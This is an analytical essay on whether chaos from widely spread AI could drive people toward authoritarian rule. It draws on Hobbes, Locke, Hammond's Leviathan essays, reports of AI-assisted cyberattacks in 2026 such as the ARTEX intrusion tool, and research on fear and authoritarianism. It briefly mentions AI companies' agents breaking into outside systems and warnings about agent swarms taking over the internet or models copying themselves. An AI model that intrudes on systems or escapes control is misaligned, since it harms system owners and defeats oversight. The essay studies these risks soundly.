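# Could disorder from the spread of AI open the way to strongmen and concentrated power?

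## The argument and its five links

Powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken states if it spreads to almost everyone. It could overwhelm the sources people rely on for information and make attacks easier. According to one argument, frightened people would then accept, or demand, a ruler, army or company able to restore order, and might never get back the power they handed over. Writers on AI policy have made versions of this argument since at least 2023, but the underlying idea goes back to the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

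The argument is awkward because wide access to AI is itself a common proposal for preventing concentrated power. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk and wants AI capabilities spread broadly, disagreeing with safety thinkers who would prefer a few tightly controlled models. In *Openness in AI development*, Giandana Gigena (2026) of the digital rights organisation Access Now describes initiatives in which openness gives people more say over AI. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, worries about control by a few powerful players, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* (2026). People who make the disorder argument also fear concentrated power, but they doubt that spreading AI makes it less likely.

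Here, diffusion means the spread of powerful AI capabilities from a few developers to many users, groups and states. Disorder is a lasting fall in a state's ability to protect people, keep services running or establish agreed facts, so a bad week of cyberattacks does not count. Consolidation is the process by which one actor gathers power and removes the checks on it. Lock-in is an arrangement of power or values so entrenched that nobody inside it can change it for a very long time. A general who seizes a capital and dismisses the courts has consolidated power, but if the regime collapses when the general dies, there was no lock-in.

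### Hobbes's sovereign and Locke's lions

Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) with the English Civil War fresh in memory. In chapter 13, he argues that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and wit, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Roughly equal abilities give people roughly equal hopes of getting what they want, and two people who want a thing they cannot share become enemies. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their own safety requires. Because of them, even people who would gladly live within modest bounds cannot count on surviving by defence alone, so they too have a reason to strike first.

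For Hobbes, war lasts as long as people have no assurance of peace, even when nobody is fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. During such a war, people farm, build and trade little because they can't be sure of keeping the results. This definition fits the worry about AI rather well, because even if few people ever carried out an attack, everyone would be uncertain about who could.

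Fear of death inclines people towards peace, but it is not enough to secure it. In chapter 14 Hobbes argues that each person should give up the right to everything only when others do the same, because anyone who does so alone is left open to attack. Promises don't help unless something enforces them. In chapter 17 he rejects three lesser remedies. Small groups fail because a few extra fighters on the other side can overwhelm them. A large crowd fails if each member follows his own judgement. A commander appointed for one battle or one war fails because the allies turn on each other once their common enemy is gone. Hobbes concludes that people must hand their strength to one man or one assembly and submit their wills to that ruler's judgement. He calls this common power the Leviathan.

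Hobbes thinks the power must be permanent because temporary power leaves the problem unsolved. But either an assembly or a single man can hold it, so his argument supports undivided authority, not necessarily a strongman. He also allows for a sovereign whom nobody chose, who conquers people and spares their lives in return for obedience.

John Locke, writing a generation later, accepted more of this than one might expect. His *Second Treatise on Government* (1690) describes life without government as free but full of fear, because people who judge their own cases favour themselves and punish others too harshly. They lack a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out a sentence. But Locke objected to absolute monarchy as the remedy. Absolute monarchs "are but men", and a man who commands a multitude and still judges his own case has the same fault, but with an army to enforce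 his judgments. Locke thought such a ruler's subjects were worse off than people with no government, who may at least resist an injury.

In *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke grants that an absolute ruler may well keep the peace among his subjects, but out of self-interest, as an owner stops his working animals from hurting one another. The subjects still have no protection from the ruler himself, and Locke writes that calling this safety assumes people guard against polecats and foxes but are content to be devoured by lions.

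Hobbes's forecast partly survives this objection, because frightened people may strike a bargain even if it is foolish. Locke himself supposed that early communities had trusted one excellent man without setting conditions, and had felt unsafe only when worse successors inherited his authority. They then moved lawmaking into a collective body. Hobbes predicts that people will submit to a ruler, and Locke adds that once they find they have no appeal against him, they will start looking for protection from him too. Their dispute is therefore partly about fact, and much of it depends on whether people can still act on that discovery by the time they make it.

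### The modern versions

The economist Samuel Hammond brought Hobbes into the debate about AI in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation. He asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. Society could respond in three ways: people could change their norms and stop caring about privacy, they could adapt with lead underwear and shielded houses, or the state could ban the glasses and build an apparatus to inspect everyone's eyewear. Hammond rules out voluntary restraint as unstable because each person gains from having the glasses whatever others do, so everyone would soon have them even if all preferred a world without them.

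Hammond expects a mixture of these responses, only the last of which builds a Leviathan. He notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans changed their attitudes, fortified their airports and gave the state new surveillance powers, all at the same time. He thinks they overreacted. The fear later subsided, but the measures stayed, and officials used some of them against domestic threats. He expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare as well, but this does not reassure him, because a small minority can determine the rules for everyone. For example, many shared spaces ban peanuts even though fewer than 2 per cent of Americans are allergic to them.

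Hammond therefore argues that AI puts liberal democracy on a "knife edge" between a panopticon, which restores order worldwide through constant surveillance, and state collapse and political fragmentation. He warns that if the means of attack spread faster than defences and habits can adapt, people who release every model openly in the name of freedom could hasten the arrival of the Leviathan, or all-powerful state, that they most fear.

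In the second Foundation for American Innovation essay, he restates Hobbes in economic terms. He argues that the more technology empowers individuals, the more costs they can impose on one another, and that places where those costs are high tend to have either civil conflict or draconian enforcement. This revives the premise of equality in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. A modern state can normally do far more harm to any citizen than a citizen can do to it, and AI might narrow that gap.

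Hammond's own forecast, however, ends with a fragmented country rather than a dictator. The third Foundation for American Innovation essay sketches what happens if the US government hardly adapts. Private providers take over services and security, neighbourhoods run their own drones and face recognition, and by the 2040s the country is a patchwork of small jurisdictions, some flourishing and some not. Hammond offers this as informed speculation, but it seriously complicates the argument, because in this scenario many small providers meet the demand for order. Residents of a gated city give up a good deal of liberty to whoever runs it, but no single actor gains control of the whole country.

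Such a patchwork might not last. Hammond argues in the second essay that, without dramatic technological change, small competing jurisdictions would merge or be conquered, and in his scenario strong states absorb failed neighbours. His historical model is the printing press, which he credits with helping to cause civil wars and then the consolidated nation-state. But he also holds that individual rights and the rule of law developed inside those centralised states, so in his account the consolidation that followed disorder did not lead to lock-in.

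*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) places the two dangers in a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their framework, free societies live in a "narrow corridor" where the power of the state and the power of society balance. The absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights, lies on one side of the corridor, and the despotic Leviathan, a state strong enough to crush society, lies on the other. The corridor is narrow because both state and society keep trying to expand their power, and because new technology can shift the balance without anyone intending it.

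Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision, could push a society out of the corridor on either side. A government might use it for surveillance and automated enforcement, which could lead to despotism. Or individuals and private groups might adopt it faster than the government does, and Bullock and colleagues write that the state's ability to govern could then erode. They treat these as separate failures. Anyone who believes that the absent Leviathan leads to the despotic one has to explain why a society would cross the whole corridor instead of stopping inside it, with the state repaired and its power effectively limited.

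Tristan Harris, a technology critic, comes closer to joining them. In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) contrasts two policies. "Let It Rip" would give everyone the latest models and probably lead to chaos: floods of deepfakes, more fraud, hacked infrastructure and dangerous biology. "Lock It Down" would confine AI to a few trusted companies or a state and probably lead to dystopia. Harris introduces locking down as something people might propose in response to chaos, so they could choose it calmly, well before any collapse. He does not predict that chaos will drive them to it.

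Aza Raskin, who works with Harris, does say that wide distribution of AI ends in uncontrollable chaos, which then makes a move to dystopia more likely. He says this while introducing an interview with Hammond in *The Narrow Path* (2025), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode, but does not explain the mechanism.

If there is a trade-off between chaos and dystopia, a society deciding how widely to spread AI can look for a tolerable balance between them. But if chaos causes dystopia, spreading AI beyond some point raises both risks, and wide access no longer protects against concentrated power.

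### Taking the claim apart

The causal version contains at least five separate claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. *Serious disorder occurs.* Diffusion has to produce a lasting failure of protection, services or agreed facts, despite whatever defences AI also makes possible.
2. *The disorder creates demand for order.* Enough people become willing to give up liberties or limits on power in return for safety and predictability. They might instead adapt, as with the shielded houses in Hammond's example, or demand a more competent ordinary government.
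3. *Some actor can supply order.* A provider of order is a ruler, army, movement or company able to protect people when the ordinary state cannot. Hammond describes the Taliban in Afghanistan as a provider of last resort. There may be no such actor, or there may be dozens.
4. *Institutions fail to limit that actor.* Courts, legislatures, elections and rival centres of power do not hold, and consolidation follows.
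5. *Its rule outlasts the emergency.* This could mean ten years or, at the extreme, lock-in.

The probability of the whole sequence is a product of conditional probabilities. Write D for disorder, W for the public's wish for order, S for a supplier, F for the failure of institutions and L for lasting rule. Then, in a world where AI has spread widely:

P(all five) = P(D) × P(W | D) × P(S | D, W) × P(F | D, W, S) × P(L | D, W, S, F)

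The upright bar means "given that". If each of the five terms were 0.5, to take an illustrative figure, the product would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. With each term at 0.8, it would be about 33 per cent. Someone who finds every step "fairly likely" may therefore be committed to anything from a remote risk to a one-in-three chance, depending on what "fairly likely" means. A single weak link also lowers the product sharply, to about 4 per cent if four terms are 0.8 and one is 0.1.

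This formula is more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating the overall probability, because it is easy to misuse in two ways. First, each probability depends on the earlier links having happened. Courts may hold much less often when people are frightened and a capable protector stands ready than they do in quiet times. A state too weak to stop attacks may also be too weak to restrain a general, in which case multiplying peacetime probabilities gives too low a figure. Second, splitting the argument into more steps can bias the result downward. A sceptic can divide any story into twenty steps, give each a modest probability and get a product close to zero.

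The product also does not measure the total danger of concentrated power, because a government could build a surveillance state without any disorder. Hammond says in the podcast interview that some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable, whether or not that is good. The risk from disorder is a reason against spreading AI widely only if it is greater than the risk that wide access removes by preventing any one actor from monopolizing AI. Neither Hammond nor Raskin estimates that difference.

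Events also need not follow the sequence the formula suggests. Hobbes observed that people, unlike bees and ants, can use words to make evils look larger or smaller than they are. A would-be ruler can exaggerate disorder in this way, or create some. Then the supplier comes first, the fear second, and the real disorder may never become serious. Locke describes another sequence, in which a ruler neglects the laws until nobody can enforce them, and this failure of institutions produces the anarchy.

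Governments can clamp down even without public demand. Hammond expects them to be tempted to do so as soon as they see AI as a threat to their own sovereignty. He points to China, whose leaders responded to revolts abroad, in Tunisia and Cairo, by tightening surveillance of the internet at home.

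## How the spread of AI could weaken states and multiply attacks

Wide access to AI could lead to disorder in at least three ways. It could enable more people to cause serious harm, overwhelm public agencies with requests and intrusions, and let private groups do the state's work so well that people stop relying on the state. Much of the evidence so far concerns cyberattacks, which rose sharply in the autumn of 2026.

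### A few attackers among many users

Almost nobody who uses AI wants to hurt anyone, so the danger comes from a tiny share of a very large number. A rough way to estimate it is:

successful attacks = people with access × share willing to attack × success rate

Suppose 100 million people have access to a capable AI system and one in a million would use it for a serious attack. That makes 100 attackers. If each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, one attack succeeds on average. If AI raises that chance to 20 per cent, an average of 20 attacks succeed, even though the number of attackers hasn't changed.

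If these are yearly figures and the attacks are independent, about 37 per cent of years would pass without a successful attack at the lower rate. At the higher rate, there would be one every two or three weeks, and a year without one would practically never happen. That is closer to the lasting insecurity Hobbes compared to foul weather than to a brief disruption.

Repeated tries can raise an attacker's chance of success without any gain in skill. Someone with a 1 per cent chance at each try has about an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.99²⁰), and software can make those tries overnight for very little money.

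Better defence lowers the success rate again. If it stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the 20 successful attacks become 10. To get back to one, it has to stop 19 out of 20. If access meanwhile grows to a billion people, 1,000 of them are willing attackers, and defenders have to stop 199 out of every 200 attacks that would otherwise succeed.

The formula only counts attacks, but one long power cut may do more damage than twenty thefts of customer records. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses a version that includes severity: expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity. Defenders can therefore also reduce harm by limiting what a successful attacker can reach.

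It is unclear how much AI helps amateurs. The Record quotes a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), about AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". But a November alert from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), republished in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes people with minimal technical expertise attacking several targets at once. If only skilled people benefit, most of the 100 willing attackers in the example remain harmless.

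### Agencies that work at human speed

Many public offices cope with their workload only because an application, complaint or appeal takes somebody an evening to write. AI assistants remove much of that work. An appeals office that can decide 1,000 cases a week keeps up if it receives 950. If it receives 1,100, about 16 per cent more, its backlog grows by 100 cases a week and passes 5,000 within a year, even if every appeal is legitimate and nobody is attacking the office.

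Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to strain many institutions in this way, by speeding up social change and making it harder to govern. They also think AI could help institutions keep up, for example by letting regulators adjust rules in real time. The appeals office could clear its backlog with AI agents of its own, if the law allowed it and people trusted the decisions.

Agencies also have to repair their software faster. Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. In Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, says organisations can either install repairs at machine speed and risk breaking essential systems, or delay and leave the flaws open to attackers.

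In November 2026 the United States had a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and disruptions at banks. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that hurried and poorly tested updates cause such outages, and that the country was seeing both outages and attacks. Officials said they had no evidence that the wider series of disruptions was coordinated or malicious. But stranded passengers can't easily tell a failed update from an attack, so defensive work that goes wrong could frighten people too.

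### The absent Leviathan

A state can also lose authority without anyone attacking it or flooding its offices. Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could lead to an "absent Leviathan" in this way. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how likely this is.

The spread of AI could begin to weaken states because companies can adopt useful tools faster than government agencies, which have to fit them to their procedures and legal duties. Bullock and colleagues cite an evaluation of a model that helped a tax department find bogus firms. Inspections confirmed that the firms the model identified did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the results and followed up late and inconsistently.

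Legal limits add to the delay. In the second Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond imagines a nearly perfect AI lie detector. The US Constitution protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, so the government could not make a suspect take the test. But an employer could secretly record a worker's face and analyse it, and a law against this would be almost impossible to enforce. Hammond expects such limits on government and faster private adoption to weaken liberal states relative to the societies they govern.

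Private groups could become much better at organising. Bullock and colleagues imagine "AI-native" organisations that use hundreds or thousands of AI agents to coordinate people and machines, and that might outcompete traditional hierarchies. Agents could also negotiate and enforce bargains that now cost too much to arrange. For example, a factory and its neighbours might settle a dispute over smoke without a regulator. Hammond, following the economist Ronald Coase, thinks that governments took on many of their jobs because private bargaining was too expensive, and that cheaper bargaining would leave governments with less to do.

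The state would also find it harder to see what it governs. The political scientist James C. Scott called this visibility "legibility". Governments can regulate only what they can measure, so they register births and demand financial reports. Bullock and colleagues think AI could help people hide behind intricate financial structures and synthetic identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than any authority could follow. The losses might then compound, since a government that collects less tax has less to spend on services, and people with poor public services have more reason to buy private ones. Malicious groups could also use AI to undermine elections or coordinate insurgencies.

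Technology has often strengthened states, though. Bullock and colleagues note that electronic payments exposed transactions that cash had hidden and helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India, although cryptocurrencies gave criminals new ways to launder money. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US government between 1817 and 1905, which found that the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. States have also adapted to stronger societies. When industrialisation made mass movements easier to organise, democracies responded with social security and formal collective bargaining.

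An absent Leviathan also might not lead people to want a strongman. People who get good protection from a private firm may hardly notice that the state has weakened, and they have no obvious reason to call for a strong ruler. They would have a reason if the firms failed to protect them, excluded those who could not pay, or began to fight each other.

### The delay between attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or absorb the attack. AI makes both easier. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the programmer fix it or a thief exploit it.

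In the long run this may favour defenders, because one repair protects everyone who installs it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech by Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. He said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But an attacker needs to find only one organisation that hasn't installed a repair.

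A hypothetical example shows why timing matters. Suppose attackers once needed 60 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and a hospital took 30 days to install the repair, leaving it a month to spare. AI then cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital's to ten. The hospital is now three times as fast, but attackers have nine days to break in after each announcement. If the hospital later learns to install repairs within hours, it will again be protected before the attack is ready.

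A ruler who gained emergency powers before the software was safe would not have to give them back afterward. So a few bad years could matter more to the disorder argument than the balance that follows them.

British officials think attackers have the advantage for now. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* predicts easier and faster attacks in the near term and better defences later. Futurescot describes an NCSC plan for future defences in which "red" AI agents look for weaknesses while "blue" agents detect and contain intrusions in real time. But the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if its agent crashes someone else's server, while a hospital harms itself if its agent crashes one of its own.

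The length of the delay also depends on how soon attackers get the best models. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, can refuse customers or watch for misuse. No company has that control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged closed ones in cybersecurity.

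Defenders therefore get several months' warning. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet. If Epoch AI's lag holds, downloadable models could have similar abilities by mid-2027. Some attackers won't need to wait, because they can buy illegally resold access to closed models.

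### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm governments and businesses with attacks were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). The attacks that followed relied largely on ordinary weaknesses.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, describes how attackers took software that security teams had built to test their own defences and used it against other people's networks, often running it on cheap open models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The tools did make attacks faster, more persistent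 and cheaper. The NCSC thought that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily, though future tools might be stealthier.

ARTEX, the tool that drew the most attention, is an open-source program that uses a language model to automate break-ins, from finding targets to copying out their data. According to the FBI alert in JC Post, attackers have misused it since at least August and in some intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours. Attackers used ARTEX to take personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also compromised a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

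ARTEX also shows that diffusion is hard to reverse. Its developer withdrew it in October, but others kept copying and modifying it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, and calls ARTEX one example of a shift to largely automated attacks. The FBI named no victims. Earlier that week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving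 automated AI tools, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Neither agency gave a total, so people outside them cannot tell how many attacks there have been.

Not all of this hacking can be attributed to the spread of AI, either. PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026) reports that US officials think China-affiliated hackers most likely carried out recent intrusions at the two agencies. A large state can develop or buy advanced tools even if nobody else has them. The South Korean thefts are better evidence for the argument, since the attackers used a freely available program for much of their work.

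### Terrorism from war-torn states

Computer crime is a poor guide to the rarer attacks that could kill many people. Kempkey and colleagues judge that more small wars, including civil wars and proxy wars, would probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI improves.

Part of their reasoning is that a model can explain how to build a weapon, but fighters in a war learn how to use it under real conditions and evade countermeasures, and they can take this experience elsewhere. Kempkey and colleagues point to drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. Reports claimed that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training, but these reports came after the rise in attacks. Kempkey and colleagues also stress that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread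 from conflict zones so far.

AI could also help people plan attacks alone, without accomplices who might betray them. Kempkey and colleagues think this will probably raise the number of attempts and the share that succeed. They are less sure about severity, because a good plan does not remove the physical obstacles to carrying it out. They are least confident that AI could replace the decades of training and funding that armed networks now need to work together.

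These judgements cover only the direction of change, so an increase rated "highly likely" could still be small. Kempkey and colleagues also assume that armed groups get access to capable AI, but they do not forecast when that might happen. They say the true effect could be smaller than they think or, especially for biological attacks, much larger.

If they are right, disorder could spread between countries. A state that loses control of its territory could become a training ground for attacks on functioning states. The researchers cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since 1946.

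### Why the damage may stay limited

Many security specialists think people exaggerate the danger of AI hacking. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them in September for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, after AI companies' own agents had broken into outside systems. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne objected to the assumption that AI that can hack some things can hack everything, and therefore control everything. Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, said that companies could restrict what agents may do and watch for unusual behaviour, though this would make the agents somewhat slower and less capable.

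Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, survive on the internet or escape law enforcement.

Some of these objections concern a different danger. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said not to expect Anthropic's best models to copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need what are in effect supercomputers. That is a good reply to fears of runaway AI, but it hardly applies to criminals who download a smaller model. The more general point that known controls work is relevant to them, and the NCSC's findings two months later support it.

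But organisations have to use the controls, and many failed to stop the attacks of 2026 even though these were largely preventable. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving long-standing weaknesses in place. A flaw that went unnoticed for years did little harm when finding it took a skilled person's time, but a tool can now find it in minutes.

Attackers' motives also limit the damage. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals. Thieves need victims who can still pay, and spies usually want to stay unnoticed inside a working system. Neither gains much from the collapse of a state, so even a large rise in theft and spying could leave people poorer and more anxious while the government kept functioning. Terrorists and hostile states at war have different aims,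 but they account for only a small part of what the agencies have described.

The harm so far falls far short of state failure. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks the NCSC has seen caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold in a network. The US government grades cyber incidents from zero to five, and Matthews describes the top level as an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. The published accounts of the autumn attacks describe stolen data, interrupted services and compromised agencies, but do not suggest that any government lost the ability to police its territory, collect taxes or pay its staff.

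An attack on a power grid could be much worse, because a long outage would also disrupt water, banking, fuel and hospitals. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. A successful attack would count as disorder in the sense used here only if the state could not restore those services or could not stop the attacks from recurring.

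## Does fear make people want authoritarian rule?

For disorder to produce a dictatorship by the route Hobbes described, frightened people must come to want a ruler whom courts and elections cannot restrain. Fear could also have milder effects, such as making people want more police and wider surveillance, or think better of their current leaders. Support for surveillance could prepare the way for an unrestrained ruler. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, political scientists and psychologists have mostly studied the milder reactions. They have found that fear usually changes opinion only slightly, and they disagree about whose opinions change.

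### Measuring the predisposition

An authoritarian predisposition is a stable preference for uniformity and group authority over difference and individual autonomy. A person can have it without wanting a dictatorship, and may be content in a democracy whose leaders and customs seem settled.

Researchers usually measure authoritarianism with four questions about raising children. They ask whether it is more important for a child to be respectful of elders or independent, obedient or self-reliant, well-mannered or curious, and well behaved or considerate. People who choose respect, obedience, manners and good behaviour score highest. Political scientists call people at the other end of the scale "libertarians", but the term here doesn't refer to views on taxes or free markets.

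The questions don't mention politics, so news of a bombing should not change the answers much. *What Are You Afraid of?* (Stevens and Banducci, 2022) compared British voters' answers in three surveys over about a year. The average hardly changed, and individuals' scores in any two surveys correlated at about 0.75, which is high for a four-question scale.

The psychologist Bob Altemeyer's right-wing authoritarianism scale uses direct questions about political and moral opinions. It combines submission to leaders, aggression towards people who defy them, and attachment to conventional values. Scores change in response to events. *Authoritarianism Beyond Disposition*, a review by Schnelle, Baier and colleagues (2021), cites a meta-analysis concluding that the scale measures social attitudes more than a fixed personality. The child-rearing questions are therefore better for identifying who was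 predisposed before an attack, while Altemeyer's scale is better for identifying whose attitudes changed after it.

### Whose opinions change

The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner argue that people with an authoritarian predisposition react to "normative threat" rather than to danger as such. Normative threat is the sense that leaders no longer deserve trust or that people no longer share the same beliefs. When this threat is low, these people's political views may be much like everyone else's, but they become less tolerant as it rises, while libertarians stay as they were or become more tolerant.

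Marc Hetherington, with Elizabeth Suhay and Jonathan Weiler, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that fear mainly changes the minds of libertarians. In *Threat and Authoritarianism*, Hetherington and Weiler (2009) reject the common view that the authoritarian predisposition lies dormant until a threat activates it. They think people at the authoritarian end are always on guard, so an attack gives them little new reason to change their minds, while libertarians normally feel safe enough to put liberty first but change when they become afraid. Hetherington and Suhay found this pattern in the United States after September 2001.

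Fear would help a would-be strongman much more if it moved libertarians towards him than if it only hardened people's existing leanings. Hardening would give him more determined supporters but also more determined opponents, while a shift among libertarians would win over people who would otherwise have resisted him. Schnelle and colleagues describe one explanation for why libertarians might move: people who are used to relying on themselves lose their sense of control during a crisis and look to an outside authority to replace it.

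Stevens and Banducci thought both accounts could be true at once. They used the British Election Study, which was interviewing about a thousand people a day when a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena in May 2017. The share of respondents who named terrorism, security or a related fear about immigration as the country's most important issue rose from 12 per cent before the bombing to 33 per cent afterwards. The increase was largest among people who scored high on authoritarianism.

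Although fear of terrorism did not grow most among libertarians, their other opinions varied most with it. Stevens and Banducci compared respondents who perceived a high terrorist threat with similar respondents who perceived a low one. Libertarians who perceived a high threat scored 0.18 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, in preferring immigration control to access to the European single market. The difference among authoritarians was 0.10. On most other questions, including nuclear weapons and national identity, only libertarians' answers differed noticeably with perceived threat.

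Normative threat had the opposite pattern. Stevens and Banducci measured it by how far respondents thought they stood from the main parties and their leaders. Where it was high, authoritarians were 0.09 further to the right and libertarians 0.11 further to the left. The researchers then combined both kinds of threat to estimate the effect of the bombing itself, which was small. Libertarians became 1.6 percentage points more likely to prefer the Conservative leader, Theresa May, as prime minister, and authoritarians became 0.5 points more likely.

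These results are weaker evidence about support for dictatorship than they may seem. The researchers surveyed different people before and after the bombing, and those who named terrorism as the main issue may differ from other voters in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The seven outcomes included public housing and environmental protection, but none concerned suspending elections or ignoring courts. A voter can want a nuclear deterrent and less immigration and still expect the government to leave office if it loses an election.

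Suppose AI-assisted attacks shut down hospitals in several cities and nobody can establish who was responsible. On Feldman and Stenner's account, the public's reaction would depend largely on how the authorities look. There is no obvious group to blame, but officials who cannot name a culprit may seem helpless, and rival parties may each accuse the enemy they already had. People predisposed to authoritarianism would then become more authoritarian, and libertarians would resist them. On Hetherington and Suhay's account, who was responsible hardly matters if people fear for their lives. Closed hospitals might frighten libertarians into accepting harsh measures, while the theft of bank customers' data, as in South Korea this autumn, probably would not.

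Stevens and Banducci's account implies that both groups could change if the danger is physical and leaders quarrel over it. In their view, American politicians' unity after September 2001 kept normative threat low, so mainly libertarians changed. In Britain in 2017, the opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn linked the terrorist attacks to foreign policy and cuts to police funding, and the press attacked him in turn. An attack that nobody can trace seems more likely to cause such a quarrel, though this extends the theories well beyond the bombings and political disputes on which researchers have tested them.

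### How far opinion moves

The broadest evidence comes from Godefroidt's meta-analysis, *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes*, which pools 1,733 estimates from 326 studies conducted from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents. Exposure to terrorism, or fear or anger about it, had an average correlation (r) of 0.126 with hostility to outgroups, 0.131 with political conservatism, and 0.090 with rally effects, meaning greater trust in leaders and national institutions after an attack.

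A correlation of zero means no relationship, and one means a perfect relationship. If 100 people who had lived through an attack and 100 who had not were ranked together by how conservative they are, a correlation of 0.13 would put about 55 of the exposed people and 45 of the others in the more conservative half. If the attack made no difference, that half would contain about 50 from each group. In another illustration, from Godefroidt, terrorism would move someone with neutral feelings about the US Republican Party from 50 to about 57 on a scale from 0 to 100.

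"Conservatism" here covers views on subjects from military policy to civil liberties. The correlation was higher, at 0.164, for support for stricter security at the expense of civil liberties, which is close to what "demand for order" means in this argument. It was 0.170 for right-wing authoritarianism.

How researchers measured terrorism also affected the result. When they asked people how threatened they felt, the correlation with conservatism was 0.158. When they compared people before and after a real attack, or showed some participants news of one, it was only 0.072. In the example above, that would put about 53 of the exposed people and 47 of the others in the more conservative half. The lower figure probably better reflects an attack's effect, because people who already favour strict rule may also be more inclined to feel threatened.

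The attacker's identity seems to matter too. The correlation with conservatism was 0.130 for Islamist terrorism and 0.076 for terrorism with other known motives. It was 0.155 when researchers left the type of terrorism unspecified, but this may not mean that people react the same way without a culprit, because people asked about "terrorism" in general can easily picture a familiar enemy. That would be harder after a water supply failure with no known cause.

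Rally effects are the least dependable of the three. The correlation was 0.224 in studies of the September 2001 attacks and 0.061 in other studies. It was almost exactly zero in Israel, which has experienced far more terrorism than most rich countries. Godefroidt suspects that much of the supposed general effect was Americans rallying around President George W. Bush.

Natural experiments in Europe, Russia and Israel support that suspicion. Eight deadly jihadist attacks happened while the European Social Survey was under way, so researchers could compare people interviewed just before each attack with people interviewed just after it. On average, the attacks had no reliable effect on trust in the police, the legal system, parliament or politicians. The largest average change, in trust in parliament, was about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 10 and could have been due to chance. Trust rose clearly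 after the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, but Russians trusted their police and courts less after the 2011 bombing of a Moscow airport.

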